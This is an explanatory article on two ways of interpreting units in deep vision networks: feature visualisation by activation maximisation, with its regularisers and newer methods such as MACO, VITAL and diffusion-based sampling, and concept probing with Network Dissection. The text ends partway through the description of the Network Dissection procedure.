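# Visualisation and concept probing as ways to explain deep vision networks

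## Two ways to explain what a unit in a vision network does

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions of numbers, until the scores mostly agree with labels that people have given to example images. The finished weights come with no explanation of what they do, which interpretability research tries to provide. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) separates explanations of a single decision, such as a heat map of the pixels that contributed to one prediction, from explanations of what a hidden part of the network responds to across all images.

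The survey describes two families of methods for explaining what a hidden part of a vision network does. One produces a picture that activates the part as strongly as possible and leaves a person to interpret it. The other measures how well the part's activity matches concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as colours, textures and objects. Both families date from before 2020, but *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) still lists the best-known member of each, feature visualisation and network dissection, among the methods for interpreting vision models.

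### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights that slide over the layer's input. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative sum with zero. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A filter and its map make up one channel. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, so a channel deep in the network depends on a large area of the image. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes the usual progression from edges and simple textures in the first layers, to more complex textures and patterns in later layers, to objects and parts of objects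 in the last convolutional layers. Fully connected layers at the end link these to the classes.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead starts by cutting the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side. It turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest model), so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 lists. It adds information about each patch's position and puts one extra list in front, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. The lists then pass through alternating attention and MLP blocks. An attention block mixes information between all the lists, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other in the first layer. An MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, here a small two-layer network) processes each list separately. Every block adds its result to its input, and researchers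 call the running total the residual stream. The classifier at the end uses only the final state of the class token.

A *unit* is one channel of a convolutional layer, or one neuron of another kind of layer, treated as a single thing to explain. Its *activation* is the number, or the map of numbers over image positions, that it outputs for a given image. Researchers often reduce a map to one number by taking its average or maximum (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*). This makes units easier to compare but discards where in the image the response occurred. A network can have thousands of units. The convolutional network InceptionV1 has over 5,000 channels, and the smallest of the vision transformers has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 MLP blocks.

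One can explain directions in a layer's activation space as well as single units. A layer with 512 units assigns 512 numbers to each image position, which define a point in a space with one axis per unit. A *direction* in this space is a weighted combination of units, and one can ask what it responds to, just as one can for a unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats networks as representing features of the input by directions, and gives a reason to expect those directions to line up with the unit axes in some layers but not in others. Convolutional layers and MLP blocks apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes features more likely to align with the axes. The residual stream has no such step, so one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have a network that behaves identically with completely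 different axes. An explanation of "coordinate 41 of the residual stream" therefore describes a nearly arbitrary choice of axis.

People have disagreed about whether the axes are special, even where they ought to be. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, recounts an earlier finding that single neurons are no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. But *Learned Features* reports that when the Network Dissection researchers replaced a layer's channels with random combinations of them, fewer channels matched a labelled concept.

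### One unit, two answers

Suppose that a convolutional network has a unit 212 in one of its last convolutional layers. (The unit is an invention, but the two kinds of answer are the real ones.)

One researcher starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation of unit 212. This method, activation maximisation, produces a synthetic image called a *feature visualisation*. Here the image shows brown and grey fur across the whole frame, with pointed ears sticking out in six or seven places. A colleague uses *concept probing* instead. She runs thousands of labelled images through the network and checks, for each concept, whether the unit is active where the concept appears. Her result is a line in a table, "cat, IoU 0.12". IoU stands for intersection over union, which is the area that the unit's active regions share with the labelled cats, divided by the total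 area that the two cover together.

Activation maximisation and concept probing are more alike in procedure than in results. Activation maximisation searches the space of images for the one that activates the unit most, while concept probing searches a list of concepts, its vocabulary, for the one that best matches the unit. Yan and colleagues write the task of labelling a unit as ĉ = arg max sim(f, c) over all concepts c in the vocabulary C, where f is the unit's activation as a function of the image and sim is a similarity score such as IoU. Neither method can find an answer outside its search space, which explains much of what each leaves out.

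A person has to name the fur picture, and "cat", "fox", "fur" and "pointed ear against fur" all fit it. The picture also shows only what activates the unit most strongly. A shaggy carpet might activate unit 212 at 60% of its maximum, and the picture would not show this. Many feature visualisations are even harder to name because they contain patterns for which people have no word. However, a picture can reveal a property that nobody had thought to label.

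The line in the table has the opposite problem, because its name and number are easy to read too much into. "Cat" is only the best match in the vocabulary, and if nobody labelled ears, the unit cannot be named "ear". The 0.12 is not a hit rate, since a unit active only on cats' ears, which are a small part of each cat, could get the same score as a unit active on whole cats and on many dogs and rabbits. The score is respectable by the conventions of Network Dissection, which counts any unit above 0.04 as a detector. *Learned Features* shows a real dog-detecting channel at 0.203.

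An easier method uses ordinary photographs instead of synthesised images. Anyone can run a dataset through the network, sort the images by the activation of unit 212 and look at the top nine. These *natural exemplars* belong with the visualisations because a person has to look at them and decide what they have in common. Their weakness is that things occur together in photographs. If the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, the viewer cannot tell whether the dog, the ball or the pair drives the channel. A synthetic picture can help here because, as *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues, the optimisation added everything in it to make the unit fire more. Exemplars can in turn reveal a second kind of input that the synthetic picture missed, and Olah and colleagues use the two together.

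Natural exemplars are also the usual baseline. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reviews two human experiments that compared synthetic pictures with them. The comparison is fair because finding exemplars takes only a single pass over a dataset, so viewers should learn something from a feature visualisation that they would not learn from the photographs.

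### Choosing what to explain

Some units are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. They don't fit the assumption behind both answers about unit 212, that there is one thing to explain. Unit 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the feature visualisation shows eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. A table that lists only the top concept for this unit might well show "cat" and omit the cars.

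The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than the layer has units. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network can use those. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference is a small problem when each feature is rare, because features are then seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

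How much of this applies to full-sized networks is less certain, as they admit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds that even a layer with a unit for every feature can contain polysemantic units if its features don't align with the unit axes.

Researchers try to separate the mixture with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the layer's activations x into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and its decoder uses z to compute x̂, an approximation of x. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real* (2025) gives the training loss as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term penalises activity in z. Each entry of z has its own direction in activation space. Researchers explain these directions instead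 of the units, using the same kinds of pictures and concept labels.

Colin and colleagues tested on 481 people whether switching from units to learned directions helps. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction and nine that barely did, then picked which of two further photographs belonged with the strong ones. With a control against guessing from the general category of the images, participants were right 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for units in the network ResNet50, and 81.5% against 77.1% in VGG16. The gain is real but modest, and accuracy for single units was already far above the 50% expected from guessing. The directions were also hand-fitted in a sense, because for each unit the researchers learned ten directions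 from the 300 images that activated it most and kept the one that was most often dominant. Directions learned from a whole layer at once could do better or worse.

Unit 212 is fixed by the network's weights, whereas a set of learned directions also depends on the training run that produced it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that just 30% of the features in a set of 131,000 recurred in a language model. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, treat this inconsistency as a problem in both vision and language, and report that a different encoding step reduces it. Claims of a fix need checking, however, because *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one earlier design, the archetypal sparse autoencoder, to both runs having the same starting point.

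### Four meanings of "reliable"

An explanation of unit 212 can be reliable in four senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The explanation may *predict responses to new images*. A person who has seen the fur picture, or read the word "cat", should be able to tell which of two unseen photographs activates the unit more. Similarly, a concept label should match the unit beyond the images on which the match was measured. Yan and colleagues call this faithfulness and prove a bound on it. With high probability, the concept that scores highest on the sample has a true score within some margin of the best in the vocabulary, and the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images. For IoU, only images in which the unit is active or the concept is present count towards that number. With 1,000 concepts, 95% confidence and 600 such images, their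 formula gives a margin of about 0.19, which is more than the score of unit 212. With 60,000 images the margin falls to about 0.02. The bound is a worst case, and it treats each image as a whole where Network Dissection compares pixels, but it is a reason for some caution about labels for rare concepts.

An explanation may also be repeatable, meaning that somebody who redoes the work gets the same result. This can fail if a second viewer writes "fox" under the fur picture, or if a second run of the optimisation, from different noise, produces whiskers and no ears. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this for concept labels by resampling the labelled images 100 times and rerunning two methods on ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect, which relies on a model that links images with text, gave more varied labels than Network Dissection. Its labels were also more abstract, and included "fostering" and "bibliographic".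 Repeatability is useful, but a repeatable explanation can still be incomplete, since ten people could all write "cat" under the exemplars of a polysemantic unit that also responds to cars.

A further meaning is that the explanation *describes how the network processes natural images*. The fur picture is unlike any photograph, and it could in principle activate unit 212 through earlier units that photographs of cats hardly activate. It would then correctly show what activates the unit most strongly, but would be misleading about how the unit normally works. Concept probing is less exposed to this problem because it uses photographs, although the choice of dataset still matters.

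Finally, the explanation may *name something that affects the network's output*. When Olah and colleagues write that feature visualisation establishes a causal link, they mean the link from the image to the unit. Testing whether the unit in turn affects the class scores requires an intervention, such as *ablation*, which means switching the unit off and seeing what changes. A unit could match "cat" perfectly, pass every test of faithfulness in Yan and colleagues' sense, and still have almost no influence on any later layer. Colin and colleagues measured how sensitive the class score is to each unit or direction, and found their learned directions at least as influential as the units they replaced. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses an intervention to generate the explanation. The method feeds a blank white image to a vision network, turns up one learned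 direction, and has an attached language model describe the result.

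## How activation maximisation produces a picture of a unit

The fur picture of unit 212 would come from a loop that can be described in six steps. On a modern network, the loop alone produces something close to static. Researchers have spent much of the time since 2009 finding ways to prevent this, and each remedy adds something to the picture that did not come from the network.

### The objective and the loop

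Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, started from the first layer, where a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Among all inputs of a given length, the one that maximises such a sum is proportional to the weights, so one can print the weights as a picture. A unit in a higher layer has no single set of pixel weights to print, but one can still search for the input that maximises it:

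x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, a(x) is the unit's activation, and ρ is a fixed length. Without some limit on length, the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Later work mostly uses a penalty instead:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is a number that grows as the image becomes less natural by some chosen measure, and λ sets the weight given to R(x). The search then goes as follows.

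1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the activation would change if that pixel became brighter.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image, and subtract a small multiple of the penalty's gradient if there is one.
5. If the length is fixed, rescale the image to it. Erhan and colleagues used the average length of the images in their dataset.
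6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more or after a set number of rounds.

Training a network uses the same calculus, except that training changes the weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change.

Erhan and colleagues tried activation maximisation on small networks with three hidden layers, using 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starts per unit and found that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. This surprised them because an activation in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many separate peaks.

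One also has to choose which number to maximise. For a channel, it can be the activation at one position or over the whole map. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) mostly uses the whole map, which rewards a copy of the pattern at every position, so the ears of unit 212 would appear in six or seven places. For a class, one can maximise either the raw score or the probability computed from all the classes' scores. *Feature Visualization* reports better pictures from the raw score, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) prefers the logarithm of the probability, because an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and so may not show what is particular to either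 antelope.

### Two small examples

Take a unit with only two input pixels, x₁ and x₂, and allow inputs of length at most 1, so that x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1.

Suppose first that the unit computes f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next three rounds reach 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91, and the search settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This picture is proportional to the weights, so anyone who knows that the unit is a weighted sum can recover the weights from the picture and its activation of 5.

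Now suppose that the unit computes f(x) = max(5x₁, 4x₂), so that either of two features can activate it. The optimum is (1, 0), again with an activation of 5. The input (0, 1) produces 4, which is 80% of the maximum, but the picture does not show it. A unit that computed 5x₁ and ignored the second pixel would have the same picture and the same maximum, so the picture cannot distinguish the two units.

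The search can also end at (0, 1). If 4x₂ is larger than 5x₁ at the start, the gradient is (0, 4) and only the second pixel grows. This happens in two out of five starts when both pixels are drawn at random between 0 and 1. But Erhan and colleagues kept only the best of their nine results for each unit, which would discard every run that found the second feature. Varying the starting image is also unreliable in large networks, where Nguyen and colleagues report that different starting images often converge to similar results.

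### Why the unconstrained picture looks like noise

Nguyen and colleagues ran the loop without a penalty on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, to maximise its "bell pepper" output. The network classified the resulting image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine, brightly coloured static.

Activation maximisation can produce static partly because images have so many pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A simple unit might add them all up with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 in a random-looking order. If every value moves by just 0.01 in the direction of its weight, the activation rises by about 15, although no single change would be visible. Brightening a whole region does almost nothing, because the positive and negative weights cancel. The change that raises the activation fastest is therefore static that copies the signs of the weights. Real units aren't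 weighted sums, but they behave approximately like them when the image changes only slightly.

*Feature Visualization* adds an architectural cause of the noise. Many convolutional networks shrink their maps from layer to layer, either by moving a filter two positions at a time (a strided convolution) or by merging neighbouring values (pooling). As a result, some pixels feed into more of the later computation than their neighbours do, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern that every step of the loop adds to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they don't fully understand the noise, but they link it to adversarial examples, which are images with a tiny, deliberately chosen change that makes a network misclassify them. If the loop runs for long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs appears underneath the noise. The networks of Erhan and colleagues had neither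 strides nor pooling, and their input images had fewer than 800 pixels, which may be why a limit on length was enough for them.

### What each remedy adds

**Smoothness penalties.** The most direct remedy is to make R(x) the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Another is to blur the image slightly in every round. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new constraints of this general kind because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. What they add is the assumption that neighbouring pixels are alike. Edges violate it as much as static does, so the penalty also weakens edges to which the unit really responds. (A bilateral filter, which blurs while preserving edges, helps a little.)

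This is easy to miss, as the first small example shows. A very strong penalty on the difference between x₁ and x₂ forces the answer to (0.71, 0.71). The activation is 4.95, only 1% below the maximum, but the two pixels in the picture are now equal entirely because of the penalty.

**Random jitter and rotation.** Shifting, scaling or rotating the image at random before each step makes the search favour images that still activate the unit after such changes, over static that works only in exact alignment with the network's grid. *Feature Visualization* lists shifts of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees, and then a second shift of up to 8 pixels. This technique adds the assumption that small displacements don't matter to the unit. That is reasonable for a dog detector, but for a unit that responds only to lines at one exact angle, the picture would be a compromise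 between nearby angles.

**Fourier parametrisation** treats an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and changes the strengths of the waves rather than the pixels. Low frequencies make up broad shapes and high frequencies make up fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. One therefore rescales the strengths so that all frequencies would have equal energy in a typical photograph. A gradient step then changes broad patterns quickly and fine ones slowly. One also rescales the colours, using the correlations between colours in the training images.

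In principle, changing the coordinates affects only the path of the search, because the best image is the same in either set. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether that is all it does. The activation kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the search was slow and had not yet reached the best image. However, the change of coordinates also seemed to reduce fine noise when they switched off every other constraint. The distinction hardly matters to a viewer, because researchers always stop the search at some point and the picture shows whatever has formed by then.

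**Generator networks.** A much stronger constraint comes from *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). Nguyen and colleagues describe its method in their survey. They first train a second network, the generator, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. The numbers are the activations of one of CaffeNet's later layers, and the generator learns to reconstruct the original photograph from them, with an extra training term that rewards realism. To visualise a unit, they change the 4,096 numbers and leave the pixels to the generator:

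h* = arg max [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

Pictures made with a generator look almost like photographs. Earlier methods scattered fragments of an object, such as a bell pepper, across the frame, whereas the generator tends to produce whole objects in natural colours. But the generator learned those colours and shapes from photographs, so it could add them even if the unit doesn't depend on them.

**Fixed frequency magnitudes.** Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted legible pictures without a generator. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and changes only the phases. They chose to vary phase because experiments had found that people recognise objects mainly by it. Fixing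 the magnitudes halves the number of values to optimise, removes the need for λ, and prevents excess fine noise. The only random changes they needed at each step were added noise and a crop covering about a quarter of the image.

MACO holds the picture to the average spectrum of a photograph, which lowers the activation. On the transformer FlexiViT, the full method reached an average class score of 5.12. Without the crops, the noise and a final transparency mask (which hardly affects the score), it reached 11.7, but the pictures were further from real images of the class. The more natural picture is therefore not "the image that activates the unit most". Fel and colleagues also concede that a picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to expose a spurious feature, which MACO forbids.

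### The diversity term

None of these remedies helps with max(5x₁, 4x₂). For that, *Feature Visualization* proposes to optimise several pictures at once and reward them for being different. For each picture one computes a Gram matrix G, whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together and discards where, so it describes something like the picture's style. The diversity term is then

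C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices with the same proportions and 0 for matrices with nothing in common. The search maximises C along with the activations.

The diversity term can change how a unit is interpreted. A single picture of unit 143 in one of the middle layers of GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) shows eyes and downward curves, so the unit looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, which suggests that the unit detects fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset broadly support that interpretation, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. The same technique separates the cats, foxes and cars that the polysemantic unit 4e:55 responds to.

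The small example shows both the benefit and the drawback of penalising similarity. One picture is fixed at (1, 0), and a second is chosen to maximise its activation minus w times its cosine similarity to the first, comparing the inputs directly for simplicity. With w = 0.5, the second picture also ends at (1, 0), so the penalty has no effect. With w = 1.5, it moves to (−0.35, 0.94) and shows the second feature. However, the −0.35 is there only because it makes the second picture less like the first, and it lowers the activation from 4 to 3.75.

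Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report the same side effect in real pictures, where the term that rewards difference can produce unrelated details such as eyes. The term can also divide what a unit responds to in unnatural ways. One unit responds to many kinds of ball, and a viewer would like footballs in one picture and tennis balls in another, but nothing in the term makes it divide them that way. Nguyen and colleagues raise the underlying problem that nobody knows how different two pictures should be, or how to measure the difference.

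Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations*, go further and argue that the whole set of images that strongly activate a unit describes it better than the single strongest image, because a unit deep in a network tolerates many changes in its input. They found that earlier methods, which relied on varied starting points or random sampling, underestimated the variety of these images even for units in fairly low layers. The diversity term is at best a partial fix. It can reveal a second feature if someone picks a suitable weight and generates enough pictures, but four similar pictures don't rule out the existence of a different kind.

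### Why the settings don't carry over to other networks

The method from *Feature Visualization* gave its well-known results on GoogLeNet. Fel and colleagues say that the same approach needed at least a dozen kinds of random transformation on VGG, another older network, and that it fails on modern networks no matter how many kinds are added.

To find out why, they made ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes on a vision transformer and averaged the spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG. They argue that the Fourier recipe boosts low frequencies by a fixed factor, which the fine detail in the gradient outweighs once a network is deep enough. This fits the evidence, although they didn't isolate depth from the other differences between the networks. For example, a transformer's 16-pixel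 patches amount to a very large stride, and strides were already a suspected cause. Nguyen and colleagues had noted in 2019 that networks of different depth often need different settings, which makes it hard to compare two networks by their pictures. If one network's pictures show clear dogs and another's show unrecognisable shapes, the second may only have needed a different step size.

MACO was meant to end this tuning. In tests by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers assigned its pictures from the ViT transformer to the intended class 48% to 84% of the time, compared with 25% to 62% for pictures from the Fourier recipe. The results of a study with 174 people also favoured MACO. Its FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, was only slightly better (242 against 258).

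Two years later, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested MACO on ResNet50, and the network put only 29% of the pictures into the class whose score they were supposed to maximise. The two groups used different networks, image sizes and optimisers, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that MACO is still sensitive to its settings. Another caveat is that in all these comparisons, the inventors of the new method ran the old ones.

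### VITAL: matching photographs instead of maximising

Görgün and colleagues match activations instead of maximising them. They change the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs. For a class, the references are 50 random training images of that class. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

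The loss matches activations by rank. Suppose one channel has activations of 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 at four positions of the synthetic image, while in the photographs its sorted activations average 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss pulls the largest value, 0.9, towards 0.8, the next largest, 0.7, towards 0.2, and the other two towards 0. If the channel detects ears, the synthetic image starts with ears nearly everywhere, and the loss removes all but one or two. Activation maximisation does not limit how often a feature appears, so its patterns repeat.

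Photographs of animals often contain grass, so grass would appear in the picture of a hidden unit that detects ears. To prevent this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much the activation contributes to the unit, before they match the distributions.

Their main test used CLIP, the image-and-text model behind CLIP-Dissect, to classify pictures made for ImageNet classes. (ImageNet is the collection of photographs, sorted into 1,000 classes, on which these networks train.) CLIP played no part in making the pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which CLIP's first answer was the right class.

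| Network explained | Fourier recipe | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

These gains are very large, and 58 participants in a user study also found VITAL's pictures clearer. For ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised the synthetic pictures slightly more often than real photographs. That is impressive, but it raises the question of how much of each picture comes from the network and how much from the 50 reference photographs. The supplement to *VITAL* gives a partial answer. When Görgün and colleagues corrupted the reference set for ResNet50, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures fell from 66.6% to as low as 47.3%, while ResNet50's own accuracy hardly changed and was still 99.9%. So the pictures'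 legibility depends heavily on the reference photographs.

The results for 90 hidden units are more modest and, I think it is fair to say, more surprising.

Görgün and colleagues compared the synthetic pictures with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most, and computed the chance that a picture activates the unit more than a photograph does. The chance was 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier recipe and 26% for MACO. The Fourier recipe and MACO, which are designed to maximise activation, usually activated the unit less than these photographs did, at least with the settings used in the study.

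VITAL matches activations by rank and ignores where in the image they occur, so local structure can come out wrong, as in a distorted Persian cat. Scenes such as an ambulance are hard to read, and for ViT-L-32 some classes, including the scorpion, are unrecognisable. VITAL also needs tuning for each network. Most blocks have a weight of 1 in the loss, but the last block has a weight of 100 in DenseNet121 and 0.1 in ViT-L-32.

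### Sampling instead of maximising

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a distribution of images. Let p be the distribution of natural images. They look for the distribution q that stays as close to p as possible while its images have an average activation of at least some level m. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

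q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βa(x))

so each natural image keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation. The number β depends on m and sets how strongly activation counts.

This addresses the problem with max(5x₁, 4x₂). Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only two possible inputs and are equally common. With β = 1, (0, 1) makes up 27% of the samples, so a viewer who looks at a dozen will almost certainly see it. With β = 5, its share drops below 1%, and the method shows almost only the maximum. The shares also depend on p. If (0, 1) were ten times as common as (1, 0), it would make up 79% of the samples at β = 1, although it activates the unit less.

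Nobody can write down p for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image, compute the gradient of the activation with respect to that estimate, and nudge the process in that direction.

They tested the method, EnergyDPS, on learned directions in the vision model DINOv3, which they found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. For 100 random directions, they compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts. They tuned all three to similar activations (16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer) and scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, compared with 0.42 for MACO and 0.33 for DiffExplainer.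 On NRQM it scored 6.78, about the same as DiffExplainer (6.75) and higher than MACO (4.49). Four people, who did not know which method had made which pictures, rated how clearly each set conveyed a shared meaning on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92, and the other two averaged 1.92 and 1.95. Two AI raters also ranked EnergyDPS first.

Matching the activations was a good decision because it shows that EnergyDPS did not win by producing attractive images unrelated to the unit. The scores are less informative. A diffusion model is designed to produce good-looking images, so it should score well on image quality, and a clear shared meaning can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the model uses.

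### What came from the prior and what from the network

An image prior is any assumption about which images are likely, regardless of the unit being visualised. Researchers agree that pictures need a prior to be legible, but disagree about how strong it should be.

*Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a scale from no constraint, which produces static, to a search through real photographs, where it is hard to separate things that merely occur together. Generators are near the photograph end of the scale. They produce the most realistic pictures, but a viewer may not be able to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator. Fel and colleagues call the two impossible to disentangle, and Görgün and colleagues make the same objection. For example, if a generator produces a whole dog for a unit that responds only to a wet black nose, the picture is clear but wrong, and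 a viewer can't detect the error from the picture alone.

Every method relies on a prior about which images are likely. Nguyen and colleagues interpret each round of the loop as a step towards higher activation plus a step towards more probable images. Leaving out the second step amounts to assuming that all images, including static, are equally likely, which is a poor prior. Zhou and colleagues show that maximising a(x) − λR(x) finds the peak of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so adding a smoothness penalty amounts to assuming that smooth images are more likely. MACO takes its prior from the average spectrum of photographs, and VITAL takes its prior from the activations of 50 photographs selected for the very unit or class it is supposed to explain.

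This reply is correct, but some priors are harder to account for than others. We can describe what a blur or a fixed spectrum adds in a sentence and guess where it will mislead, but nobody can list what a generator or a diffusion model has learned. The 2016 generator also risks circularity, because it learned to produce images from CaffeNet's activations and was then used to explain CaffeNet. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* reports that it works only "somewhat well" on other architectures.

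Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator does not always make its pictures resemble its training images. They trained a copy of CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the pictures generated for that network had the swapped colours, even though the generator's own training images had ordinary ones.

In their best case, the picture led to a test on a real photograph. They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without any birds. This could have been a quirk of the generator, so they took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird with an image editor. The network's caption still mentioned a bird.

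## How Network Dissection matches units to labelled concepts

With *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), people label a collection of images once instead of interpreting a picture of each unit. The meaning of unit 212's result, "cat, IoU 0.12", depends on the labelled images, two cut-offs, and how common cats are in the collection.

### The labelled images

Bau and colleagues built their collection, Broden (from "broadly and densely labeled"), from five existing datasets. In most of the images, people had labelled objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned each pixel one of eleven colour names.

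| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

They merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account by the same group, gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The rows of the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

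The caution about labels for rare concepts applies most to scenes, which have the fewest images.

### From activations to a score

The program does the following for each unit k.

1. Run every image x through the network and store the unit's activation map Aₖ(x).
2. Find the threshold Tₖ that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks. A map deep in a network may have only 7 by 7 positions, and bilinear interpolation fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values.
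4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches Tₖ. These pixels form the unit's binary mask Mₖ(x).
5. For each concept c, compare the unit's mask with the label mask L_c(x):

IoUₖ,c = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, and call the unit a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

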